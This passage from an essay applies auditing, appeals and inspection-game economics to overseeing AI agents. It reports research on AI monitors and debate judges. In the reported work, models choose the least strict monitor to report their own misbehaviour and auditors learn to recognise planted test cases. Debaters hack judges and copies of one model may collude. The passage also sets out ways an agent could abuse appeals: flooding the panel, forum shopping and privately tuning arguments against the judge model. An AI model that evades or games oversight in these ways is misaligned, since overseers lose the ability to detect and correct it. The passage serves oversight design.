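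As with Tirole's supervisor, the reward for reporting must be at least as large as the guilty monitor's penalty. But a large reward tempts a monitor to accuse without investigating. Only the threat of a large penalty can prevent that, which in turn requires a large reward for the next monitor. Suppose an investigation costs 1 and succeeds half the time, and nobody can pay a reward above 10. Strulovici's proof implies that rewards far enough along the chain would have to grow by at least 5% at each step, so they would pass 10 within about 45 more steps. At that point honest monitoring stops. The previous monitor then faces no threat of a penalty and stops investigating too, as does each monitor before it, back to the first.

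Strulovici concludes that no one guards the guardians when rewards are limited and neighbouring monitors can make deals. He also doubts that Hurwicz's circle of guards would work, because each guard indirectly controls the one guarding it.

The result assumes that monitors care only about payoffs, and Strulovici concludes that institutions need some people who behave ethically. Training might give an AI auditor a similar disposition, but the owner would then have to check whether the training had worked. Another option is to end the chain with a fixed program, which can't be bribed and has nothing to gain from a false verdict. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) tested a monitor in which a language model only labels what happened at each step, and a fixed program checks the sequence of labels against the rules. Even with small labelling models, this did better than large language models that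 judged the whole log. The program still relies on a model for the labels and on a person to write rules precise enough for it to apply.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on checking auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, its courts have required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an independent auditor, who measures emissions on three visits. Each plant chose its auditor and paid for the audit. The formal safeguards were strict. An auditor could work for a plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the licence of any auditor who filed a false report.

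Plants reported paying an average of about $480 for an audit. Doing one properly cost around $800 at a textile plant, the most common kind, so many auditors had probably skipped some of the measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose about half the plants for a reform with four parts:

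- A lottery assigned each plant its auditor.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of about $900 from a central fund.
- Engineering colleges, which never did the original audits at these plants, repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The least accurate quarter of auditors received about $700 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the most accurate half $1,050.

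Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, without telling the auditors beforehand. The auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air, but 59% of the repeated readings were above it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeated readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

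#### What the reform changed

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants in the reform, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Some false reporting remained, since 39% of the particle readings by auditors in the reform fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

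About six months after the last audits, the reformed plants also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings typically vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limits barely rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit. The average reduction partly depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the highest readings are capped.

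So honest audits changed what plants did only where somebody acted on the results. An owner who ignores her auditor's reports shouldn't expect a more honest auditor to improve her worker's repairs.

#### Which part of the reform worked?

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together and had too few plants to test each change separately. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeated readings, an auditor can accept a higher fee and still take a bribe. If plants can choose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency will keep finding work even if someone repeats its readings.

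Paying auditors for accuracy began only in the second year, which provides some separate evidence that it worked. Pollution in the reformed auditors' reports had been falling, but jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the new pay started. This comparison isn't experimental, though. The lottery also reassigned auditors that year, and auditors saw how the formula scored their first-year readings, which could have made them more careful even without the new pay. There is weaker evidence that a recent repeat visit made auditors under the old system more accurate.

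The owner of a group of AI auditors could separate these effects more easily by having copies of one auditor check the same logs under all sixteen combinations of the four changes. This was harder in Gujarat because there was only one set of plants.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the results might weaken over time if the colleges began colluding with the auditors.

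### A cheap auditor and an honest one

The colleges in Gujarat were useful because they were harder to corrupt than the auditors, but they repeated only a fifth of the auditors' work. In *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, Kofman and Lawarree (1993) analysed a similar combination in a company whose shareholders can use an internal auditor, who costs nothing but may collude with the manager, and an external auditor, who is expensive but never colludes. Kofman and Lawarree found that the best contract may use the internal auditor and send in the external one at random.

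Suppose a worker agent will lose 100 if the owner learns that it overcharged her, and her internal auditor has found the evidence. An external audit costs her 40 and always reveals both the overcharge and any cover-up, for which the internal auditor would lose 300. Together, the two agents lose 100 if the internal auditor reports honestly and 400 if it hides the evidence and an external audit follows, so they gain from a cover-up only if the chance of an external audit is below 25%. The owner can therefore prevent a cover-up by ordering external audits of a quarter of clean reports, at an average cost of 10 per clean report.

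Raising the worker's penalty from 100 to 200 makes bribery harder to prevent, because the worker would now pay a larger bribe to avoid it. Honest reporting costs the worker and auditor a combined 200 and a discovered cover-up costs them 500, so the owner needs external audits after at least 40% of clean reports. This is one reason Kofman and Lawarree conclude that maximum deterrence isn't desirable, even when auditing costs nothing and punishments have no limit.

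For the maintenance service, the internal auditor could be another copy of a model the owner already runs, and the external auditor could be an engineer. A more expensive model from another company is a poorer substitute for the engineer, because the calculation requires an auditor that won't join the deal and will notice the fault, and a higher price doesn't guarantee either.

### The same tools for AI auditors

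Planting a violation is easier with AI agents than in a restaurant. The owner can copy a finished log and write a fault into the copy, so the worker never learns about it and can't warn the auditor. The hard part is making the edit look natural. To avoid the waste of a planted violation, Rahman suggests asking the worker to do something harmless instead, such as changing the colour of his socks. But an auditor rewarded for noticing socks may learn to look only at socks, so the planted fault needs to resemble the faults the owner cares about.

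*EAIR* tested AI auditors on 100 cases, 44 of which contained planted faults. Grok 4.20 Reasoning produced correctly formatted reports for 97 of the 100 cases but identified a risk in only 18 of the 44 with faults. The planted faults exposed a weakness that an owner who checked only the format of its reports would have missed. The original audit model, given only a short free-text prompt, reported risks in all 44, though its reports often left out details needed to trace the problem.

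The same test shows the limits of having another model repeat an audit. Grok and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed on only 49 of the 100 cases. When two auditors disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Grok's misses were identified from the planted faults. Gujarat had less of this problem because the colleges measured the emissions again instead of reviewing the first auditor's figures. An AI equivalent would be to run the repaired program as well as reread the log.

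Repeat audits must also cover reports that found no violations. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) analyses a model that must report which factors influenced a decision, such as whether to hire someone. If the checker examines factors in proportion to their reported importance, a model that only maximizes its reward does best by reporting that nothing mattered. An owner who double-checks only the violations her auditor reports gives the auditor the same reason to report none. The paper's remedy is a minimum chance of a check regardless of what is reported, like the fixed 20% in Gujarat.

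Random assignment matters if agents would otherwise choose lenient auditors, as the plants did. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) gave four models tools for reporting their own misbehaviour to a monitor of their choice. When the choice was between an AI and a person, most models strongly favoured the AI. When the options were an AI and a junior, senior or lead human reviewer, they sent most reports to the AI or the junior reviewer and almost none to the lead. Golchin and Wetter conclude that the models chose whichever monitor they perceived as least strict. The models usually described their misbehaviour as minor, so they may also have been following the office custom of not taking minor matters to the most senior reviewer. Either explanation has much the same effect on scrutiny, so the owner should choose the monitor herself or by lottery.

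An auditor's independence also depends on who pays it. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three criteria: who controls the auditor, which technical components it shares with the system it audits, and who could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. The same scale applies whether the auditor is a person or an agent. A separate organisation paid by the audited party gets a 2 for control, as Gujarat's auditors would have before the reform. Only an auditor that someone else appoints and pays, and that has enforceable access, gets a 3. The Gujarat results suggest that moving from 2 to 3 can make a large difference. In a market with many companies, each could pay into a common fund that assigns and pays the auditors.

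Keeping a record of each auditor's accuracy is simple, but the record takes time to become useful. If 5% of tasks contain planted faults, 1,000 audits will include about 50. An auditor that catches 90% of them will find about 45 and one that catches 80% will find about 40, a difference that luck alone can produce. After 5,000 audits the gap would be about 25, which is much harder to explain by luck. By then the supplier may well have updated the model, in which case the record describes a version the owner no longer uses.

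### What counts as payment for a model?

Bob wants his wage, and an audit firm wants its fee. For an AI auditor, "payment" could mean a reward in training, continued use, or money for its supplier, and these work in different ways.

A training reward reinforces behaviour whether or not the reward is one of the model's goals. If training deducts reward for looking, planted violations with rewards of more than 20 and penalties of more than 1.05 should favour auditors that look. But the owner may be able to avoid this deduction by not penalising the auditor for reading longer, which Ann can't do for Bob. The owner would still need to reward accuracy, since training has nothing to reinforce if every audit earns the same reward.

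After training ends, rewards no longer change the model. The owner can write in an auditor's prompt that each find earns 20 points, but that is an instruction, and the auditor may not respond to it as Bob would to money. Many of Cahyono's agents didn't respond to penalties that way.

Keeping the auditors with the best records works mainly by selection. The owner's remaining auditors will probably be better even if none of them minds being replaced. The threat of replacement might also influence a model that expects to lose something by it, but this gives the model a reason to protect its record as well as to do good work.

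The supplier's fee is the closest match to Gujarat. The supplier decides how thoroughly its auditor looks and pays for the computing. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) measured how much computing a thorough audit takes. Its full audit caught 81.5% of unsafe runs and used about 47,800 tokens, the word fragments that models process, per run. A version that used tuned rules to decide when to call the auditor caught 72.8% with about 14,600 tokens and raised half as many false alarms. Many owners might prefer the cheaper audit, but a supplier on a flat fee can switch to it without telling them and save more than two thirds of the tokens. Rahman's contract can make this unprofitable, because the supplier's managers can respond to money even if the model can't.

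### The auditor's own score

Any of these payments turns the auditor's score into a proxy that the auditor can game. Even Gujarat's formula had a gap. It averaged the differences between an auditor's readings and the repeated readings across pollutants, so a reading that was too low for one pollutant could cancel out one that was too high for another, and the auditor could score well with both wrong. Duflo and colleagues don't report that anyone did this, but an AI auditor in training would have many more attempts to find such a gap.

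Rewarding reports can also produce more of them without more useful information. When Golchin and Wetter tied a model's evaluation to using the reporting tools, the models made about 147 reports for every 100 cases that warranted one, compared with 16 when reporting was optional. Almost all the additional reports were of minor cases. They write that no model ever reported severe misbehaviour, although in one of their examples a model reported as minor a case that the judge considered severe. Basing the reward on the seriousness of the finding would address this, but it would also give the auditor a reason to exaggerate.

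Planted cases are harder to game than a count of reports, but an auditor can still learn to recognize them. Suppose it catches 95% of planted violations but only 40% of real ones. The owner will record a 95% catch rate. To discover the difference, she needs real violations that somebody found without the auditor's help, for example by rereading random logs without seeing its verdicts. If 1% of logs contain a violation, 1,000 logs will contain about ten. The auditor will have caught about four of them instead of the nine or ten expected at 95%, which is a large enough gap to notice. At ten minutes per log, the reading would take a person about 170 hours.

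## What can an appeal correct, and how can it be abused?

Even a good auditor accuses many agents that have done nothing wrong. The auditor in the earlier example flagged 5,900 of 100,000 transcripts, and 4,950 of those flags were mistakes. The owner of the maintenance service can't tell which flags are wrong without reading the transcripts. The accused agents, or the firms that run them, may be able to tell her, and a right of appeal gives them a reason to.

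### What the losing side knows

Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, based the economic case for appeals on the idea that a losing party often knows whether the decision was wrong. If mainly wronged parties appeal, the higher court rehears a small group of cases containing many of the errors, which can cost less than making every first decision more carefully. For the owner, hearing 4,950 appeals would cost about a twentieth as much as rehearing all 100,000 decisions.

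An agent appeals only the mistakes that hurt it, so appeals by the accused won't reveal any of the 50 cases of misconduct that the auditor missed. An AI agent may also know less about its own case than a human litigant would. If its session has ended, the new copy that files the appeal has only the log, which the panel can also read. The firm behind the agent is more likely to know something the panel doesn't, such as that the customer had asked for the test to be deleted.

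Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, objected that Shavell let losing parties choose whether to appeal but treated the cases reaching the trial court as fixed. A better trial court can change which cases arise, so a model that ignores this will overestimate the value of appeals. In the maintenance service, a more accurate auditor would make fewer false accusations and might also lead workers to break fewer rules, leaving fewer cases to decide.

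Schwartz also objected that Shavell's judges behave like automatons. Suppose that only wronged agents appeal. A panel that worked this out could reverse every appealed decision without reading the file. Guilty agents would then be certain to win, so they would appeal too, and an appeal would no longer be evidence that the decision was wrong. Shavell answered that the rules should forbid judges to infer an error from the fact that an agent appealed. Schwartz replied that a rational judge would draw that inference anyway.

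An owner has more control over the information an AI panel receives. She can mix appealed decisions with unappealed ones without telling the panel which are which. But if she trains the panel on the results of real appeals, it will learn how often appellants are right, even if she instructs it to ignore that.

### How the threat of appeal affects the first decision

Appeals can also prevent errors. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, modelled a judge who wants an incorrect outcome, perhaps because of a bribe. The judge can predict which decisions would lead to an appeal and avoids them.

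Suppose an arbitrator decides how much a repair firm must refund a customer. The correct refund is 50, and an appeal would cost each side 10. An arbitrator that favours customers and would like to award 90 will award only 60, because the firm would appeal against anything higher. Similarly, one that favours the firm and would like to award 20 will award 40. The arbitrator needs no penalty for being overruled, because it cares about the outcome and an appeal would set the refund at 50. In this simple version nobody appeals, so nobody has to pay for an appeal. Random checks on judges, by contrast, work only if they are carried out, and somebody has to pay for them. When judges can't predict who will appeal, some appeals do occur, and Shavell notes that the appeals process may then cost more than it is worth.

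The threat is weaker when only one side can appeal. If the customer could not appeal, the arbitrator that favours the firm would award 20. In the maintenance service, the worker can appeal a rejection but nobody can appeal an approval, so a reviewer can avoid reversals by approving everything. The owner could correct this by letting customers, or an agent that represents them, appeal approvals.

Appeals may affect a careless judge differently from a biased one. Chopard, Marion and Roussey (2014), in *Does the Appeals Process Lower the Occurrence of Legal Errors?*, showed that appeals can reduce the effort a first judge makes. Suppose a reviewer loses 10 points for each mistake that stands and 4 for each mistake that the panel reverses, and the panel reverses 70% of mistakes. Appeals then lower the reviewer's average loss per mistake from 10 points to 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8, so it has less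 reason to be careful. If its mistakes rose from 50 to 200 in every 1,000 decisions, 60 would remain after appeals, compared with 50 without them. If the reviewer lost 20 points for each reversal instead, its average loss would be 17, and appeals would make it more careful.

The owner therefore has to make reversals matter to the reviewer, but a score based on reversals can also distort the reviewer's decisions. Chopard and colleagues cite a model by Levy in which ambitious judges provoke appeals to display their ability. A reviewer that earned credit whenever the panel upheld its decision might reject sound changes if it expected the panel to agree.

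### Which appeals deserve a full hearing?

About three-quarters of appeals in the United States fail, according to *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010), and losing parties there bring hundreds of thousands of appeals a year. Shavell proposed letting appellants choose between a full hearing and a cheaper preliminary review, in which the court decides whether the case should get the full hearing.

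In his example, a full appeal costs society $100,000, a preliminary review costs $20,000, and overturning a wrong decision is worth $250,000. The review brings either good news (a 90% chance of success at a full hearing) or bad news (a 10% chance). After bad news the case should end, because a 10% chance of gaining $250,000 is worth only $25,000, less than the cost of a full appeal. After good news a full appeal is worth $225,000 − $100,000 = $125,000 on average. The table extends his example to four starting chances of success.

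| Chance of success at the start | Net value of going straight to a full appeal | Net value of a preliminary review | Best course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | −$62,500 | −$12,188 | End the case |
| 25% | −$37,500 | $3,438 | Preliminary review |
| 50% | $25,000 | $42,500 | Preliminary review |
| 80% | $100,000 | $89,375 | Full appeal |

On these figures, the review is best when the chance of success is between about 23% and 69%. Shavell would leave the choice to appellants because the court knows nothing about a case until it has spent money looking at it. But appellants don't pay the court's costs or their opponent's, so they will still appeal too often.

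A language model could do the preliminary review for much less. At $2,000, the review would be the best course for any chance between about 11% and 88%, so nearly every appeal would go through it. This assumes the cheaper review is as accurate as the expensive one. The review would also be a new proxy, and agents would learn how to get past it.

### What should an appeal cost?

A fee can screen appeals before anyone reads them. An appeal is worth filing if

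chance of winning × value of winning > fee

Suppose winning an appeal is worth 100 to an agent. An agent that the auditor wrongly sanctioned wins 80% of its appeals, and one that deserved its sanction wins 10%. The wronged agent will therefore pay up to 80 to appeal, and the guilty one only up to 10. The owner can't tell them apart and has to charge both the same fee, but any fee between 10 and 80 leads only the wronged agent to appeal.

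A fee fails to screen out guilty agents if it covers many attempts. An agent can rewrite its appeal 20 times in a few minutes. If the attempts are independent and each has a 10% chance of success, a guilty agent wins at least once with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

| What the fee buys | Wronged agent's chance | Guilty agent's chance | Fees that separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 80% | 10% | 10 to 80 |
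| Twenty independent attempts | Almost 100% | 88% | 88 to 100 |

The auditor flagged 5,900 agents, of which 950 were guilty. With a fee of 50 per attempt, only the 4,950 innocent agents appeal, and about 3,960 of them win on the first try. If the same fee buys 20 attempts, the guilty agents appeal too, and about 830 of them escape. Charging for each attempt restores the original range of fees that deter only the guilty, because each attempt then costs a guilty agent 50 for an average gain of 10.

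A fixed appeal fee works only if the stakes are similar across appeals. A guilty agent that would gain 1,000 from a win will pay up to 100 for a 10% chance, while a wronged agent with 10 at stake will pay no more than 8 for an 80% chance. The owner could set the fee at half the amount in dispute, but she may not know what a win is worth to an agent with interests outside her service.

An appellant also needs enough money to appeal. A wronged agent with a balance of 30 can't pay a fee of 50, even though the appeal is worth 80 to it. A bond that the appellant loses only if the appeal fails is easier on wronged agents. A guilty agent wins 100 one time in ten and loses the bond nine times in ten, so a bond above about 11 deters it. A wronged agent loses the bond only one time in five and would risk up to 400. With a bond of 15 per attempt, an appeal costs a wronged agent an average of 3, compared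 with at least 10 under the fee, but the agent still needs to have the 15 upfront.

### How agents can abuse an appeal

The simplest abuse is to flood the panel with appeals. If a panel can hear 100 appeals a day and one agent files 10,000, an honest appellant behind them waits more than three months. A firm might do this to protect its own agents or to hold up payments to a competitor. Bonds make flooding expensive, but they exclude agents that can't raise the money. The owner could give every firm a few appeals without a bond, but she would have to count them by firm, because if she counted by agent, a firm could get more free appeals by starting more agents.

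An agent may also appeal to postpone a sanction. Suppose it earns 5 a day from conduct that the auditor has told it to stop. If the order doesn't apply until the panel decides 20 days later, the delay is worth 100, so the agent gains from appealing whenever the fee is below 100, even if it has no chance of winning. The owner can remove this motive by applying sanctions during the appeal, but an innocent agent then loses 100 in earnings even if it wins, and a small firm may fail before the hearing. The owner can reduce this harm by holding a disputed fine in a separate account, paying interest if the appeal succeeds, and hearing suspensions before fines.

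When there are several panels, an agent may look for the most lenient one, as the models in Golchin and Wetter's experiment seemed to do with monitors. Suppose four panels each reverse 10% of deserved sanctions and a fifth reverses 60%. Random assignment gives a guilty agent an average chance of 20%, which isn't worth a fee of 50. But if the agent can see which panel it has drawn, withdraw without charge and file again, it will keep refiling until it gets the fifth. The agent must therefore pay the fee before it learns which panel it has, and a refiled case should return to the same panel. An honest appellant may then get a panel that knows little about its kind of case and be unable to switch, which matters most if it can afford only one appeal.

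An agent that knows which model will judge its case can buy access to the same model, try 20 versions of its argument in private and file the one that works. Charging for each appeal doesn't prevent this, because the agent files only one. If the private trials predict the panel's answer, a guilty agent's chance of winning rises from 10% back to 88%. The owner can draw the judge at random from several models and keep the choice secret, though an argument that exploits an error common to all of them will still work. She can also require short appeals in a fixed form and admit only evidence from the first hearing, which leaves the agent less to tune. The evidence rule is hardest on an innocent agent whose firm couldn't afford a proper investigation the first time. An exception for evidence that nobody could have found earlier would help, but the panel would then have to judge whether the evidence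 qualifies.

### Opposed advocates or one neutral investigator?

A panel can hear from both sides or send one neutral agent to establish the facts. The neutral agent may be hard to motivate, even though it sounds fairer. In *Advocates* (1999), the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole showed that two biased advocates can produce more information than one neutral agent for the same money when the principal can base pay only on the final decision.

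Suppose a panel reduces a sanction if it has evidence only for the worker and increases it if it has evidence only against the worker. If it has evidence on both sides or on neither, it leaves the sanction unchanged. Looking for evidence on one side takes one unit of effort and succeeds half the time.

The owner offers an investigator 10 if the sanction changes. If the investigator searches one side, the sanction changes half the time, and it earns 5 − 1 = 4 on average. If it searches both, it finds evidence on exactly one side half the time, so the sanction changes just as often, but it earns only 5 − 2 = 3. It will therefore search only one side. Paying the investigator when the sanction stays the same would be worse, because it could then earn the reward without searching.

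Now suppose the owner hires two advocates, one for each side, and pays each 10 when the sanction moves in its favour. If both search, there is a 25% chance for each that it succeeds while the other fails, so each earns an average of 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 after the cost of searching. The owner still pays 5 on average, but the advocates have searched both sides.

According to Chopard and colleagues, Iossa and Palumbo found that appeals restrain a self-interested judge better when the parties provide the evidence than when an independent investigator does. The case for advocates is weaker if the owner can reward an investigator directly for finding evidence. She could plant evidence for both sides in test cases and reward a neutral investigator for finding all of it. Advocates also need equal access to the logs, because each has a reason to hide whatever helps its opponent.

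### Does debate help a weaker judge?

In debate, a method Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers before a weaker judge, who may be a person or a smaller model. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which judges were less accurate with a consultant that had to defend the wrong answer half the time than with debaters. Many of the human judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

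Making a consultant defend an answer it would reject may unfairly weaken it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) avoided this by having one model defend its own solution to a programming or logic problem and letting a critic agree or disagree. They measured how well a weaker judge recognised correct and incorrect solutions, weighting the two equally.

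| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Change in the judge's score when a critic took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |

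The three pairings that improved did so mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge tended to report the critic's opinion without testing it. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings can't establish a general rule. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so an appeal hearing of this kind could consist of the appellant's case, one critique and a verdict.

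Debate may help human judges even when it doesn't help AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life. About half began with a false belief. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while talking to a single advocate left it at about 50%. The improvement is statistically significant but modest, since guessing would give 50%. The debate readers also started with lower accuracy than the people who talked to a single advocate, so they had more room to improve.

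Without any planted beliefs, debate raised the accuracy of one AI judge, GPT-5.2, from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. None of these is among the strongest models now available, but an owner who wants a cheap panel might well choose similar ones.

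Carro and colleagues also compared ways for a panel to decide. Groups of people did best when they voted separately after the debate and their votes were weighted by confidence, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges added nothing. In panels made of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, with beliefs planted in their instructions, requiring agreement lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. When seven copies discussed a case without having to agree, judges in a correct minority gave in to the majority 16.5% of the time, compared with 8.6% for judges in a wrong minority. With seven judges drawn from different models, correct minorities gave in 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8%, and discussion improved the panel's accuracy. An owner who can use only copies of one model should therefore collect their votes without letting them discuss the case.

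Advocates that appear in many cases may learn to exploit the judge. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training debaters before a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematics but also taught the debaters to hack the judge. Facing an opponent can limit this. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found less reward hacking in models trained through debate than in models trained on ordinary feedback from another model. This protection depends on the advocates continuing to oppose each other. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) warns that advanced agents might work together to deceive the judge, and this could be especially easy for two copies of one model.

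### Courts that agents can already use

Software for agent transactions is more developed for payments than for disputes. AP2, a protocol for purchases by agents, records what the user authorised, such as a particular shopping cart. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) points out that AP2 doesn't define how to hold money during a dispute, settle it or repay a customer. The paper adds a layer called ARS that holds payments until certain conditions are met and sets out when a party can claim compensation.

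In *AGNT2*, Ruan and Zhang propose a network with a standard message for opening a dispute. The message lists the parties, a reference to the evidence and one of three grounds: a wrong computation, poor quality or an out-of-date record. Software can check a computation by repeating it and a record by looking for a newer one, but somebody has to judge quality. The message has no field for a bond, so unless the network charges for disputes elsewhere, opening them could be cheap enough for an agent to flood the network with them.

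*Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that also automates the judgment. Software matches signed records against fixed rules, and a program on a blockchain then takes the offender's deposit or withdraws its permissions. In 99% of test cases, the system took less than a third of a second to check a full batch of 128 records and permanently store the batch's fingerprint. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a signature proves who submitted a record but not that the record is true. The procedure has no appeal stage, so an agent could lose its deposit over a false entry and be unable to contest the penalty.

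*Agent TCP/IP*, by Muttoni and Zhao (2025) of the Story Foundation, describes how agents that trade data or creative work can store each draft of their contract on a blockchain, which gives a later arbitrator a history of the negotiation. A dispute can go to the foundation's dispute module or to the arbitration service UMA, and then to an ordinary court if neither can resolve it.

In UMA, someone proposes an answer to a question and posts a bond. The answer stands unless someone else disputes it in time and posts a bond too. If the dispute continues, holders of UMA's token vote, and those with more tokens get more votes. Kleros, a similar service, draws jurors at random from people who have deposited its token. Jurors who vote with the majority gain at the expense of those who don't, and the losing side can pay for an appeal to a jury about twice as large. Both services reward voters for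 agreeing with each other, which is also a proxy for the truth. This reward leads to true answers if each voter expects the others to be honest, but a voter who expects the others to follow a powerful holder has a reason to follow that holder too.

A ruling in March 2025 showed the danger. Polymarket, a betting site that uses UMA, had about $7 million in trades on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. UMA's voters settled the question as "yes", although the two countries had not signed a deal. According to press reports, one large holder cast about 5 million tokens through three accounts, roughly a quarter of the votes. Since that was not a majority, other voters must have supported the result too, either because they believed it was right or because they expected it to win. Polymarket accepted that the ruling contradicted its guidance but refused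 to give refunds.

Other designs rely on a small panel of people. In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan illustrates his judicial branch with an invented dispute over a €340,000 payment, which three people have 72 hours to decide. Three days is quick for a sum of that size, but a panel that spent two hours on each case could hear only about 20 in a working week. AgentCity's adjudication branch also consists of people.

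### Which cases should people decide?

At ten minutes each, the 4,950 appeals in the example would take one person 825 hours, or about five months of full-time work. Reid and colleagues point out that named arbitrators and periods for cancelling a transaction work only at human speed. AI panels will have to decide most appeals, so the owner must choose which ones reach a person.

Actions that nobody can undo, and those involving a lot of money, should get the principal's attention first. Reid and colleagues would have the principal approve them before they happen, which is better than hearing an appeal afterwards. An AI panel can correct most smaller errors later by returning a fine or restoring an agent's access.

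Cases that divide the panel are also good candidates for human review, especially if its members run on different models. With human judges, confidence is a useful guide to accuracy. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, people were right 61% of the time after a debate, but 74% when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Unanimity among AI judges is less reassuring because they may share a blind spot, so people should also review a few unanimous decisions chosen at random. That sample should include sanctions that nobody appealed, because some of the sanctioned agents may have been innocent but unable to pay for an appeal.

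People should also hear accusations against the panel itself and disputes over what a rule means. A ruling on a rule's meaning can settle thousands of later cases, but the agent in the first case can recover only its own fine and may not think an appeal worthwhile. Shavell similarly argues that resolving conflicting decisions in a supreme court can matter more to society than to the parties, and he would let supreme courts choose their cases. The owner could likewise take up a case that nobody has paid to bring.

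Settling disputed technical facts is a poor use of most people's time. The human judges in the debate experiments were still wrong about 42% of the time on subjects they didn't know. Running the program or asking an engineer is a better way to find out whether a repair works than asking the owner. She is better placed to decide whether a customer should have to accept a slower program to get a safer one.

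A few human rulings can influence many decisions if the agents below can predict them. In a version of Shavell's 2006 model with several levels of appeal, each judge anticipates the one above, so the highest court's preferences influence decisions at every level. This influence weakens as the cost of appealing rises. If an appeal to the panel costs 10 and a further appeal to a person costs 40, the first arbitrator can award a refund up to 50 above or below what the person would choose without making an appeal worthwhile. Making the human hearing cheaper would narrow that gap but bring in more cases than people can hear. Publishing reasons for each ruling makes the next one easier to predict without adding cases.

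## How can a check be changed, hidden or randomised before agents learn to beat it?

Published rulings make the next decision easier to predict, which helps agents that want to game the check as much as it helps honest ones. The owner of the maintenance service can make her checks less predictable by inspecting at random. She can also keep some details of the checks secret, or revise the checks before agents learn how to beat them.

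### How often does the owner need to inspect?

Suppose a violation gains the worker 10 if the owner misses it and costs the worker 90 if she catches it. If she catches violations with probability q, the worker expects

10 × (1 − q) − 90 × q = 10 − 100 × q

This is zero when q is 10%, so by the earlier deterrence condition, the worker no longer gains from violations. If an inspection detects 80% of violations, the owner has to inspect 12.5% of actions, because 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.1. She can leave seven in eight actions uninspected, provided the worker can't tell which ones. The American air monitors that ran every sixth day covered about 17% of days, which would be more than enough in this example. But the dates were public, so the chance of detection on the other five days was zero.

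Game theorists began to study such problems during the Cold War, when Melvin Dresher (1962) analysed how an inspector who can make only a few visits should check compliance with an arms-control treaty. In an inspection game, the inspector and the agent each respond to the other. Suppose an inspection costs the owner 1 and catching a violation saves her 25. Inspecting a violation then saves her 20 on average, so inspections pay for themselves only if at least one action in 20 is a violation. If the worker violates less often than that, the owner saves money by inspecting less, which gives the worker a reason to violate more. In equilibrium, the owner inspects 12.5% of actions, and 5% of all actions are violations.

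In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989), George Tsebelis concluded from games like this that a larger penalty need not reduce violations. If the worker's loss from being caught rises from 90 to 190, the owner needs to inspect only 6.25% of actions. She saves on inspections, but the worker still breaks the rules 5% of the time, because that rate depends on the owner's costs and savings, not the penalty.

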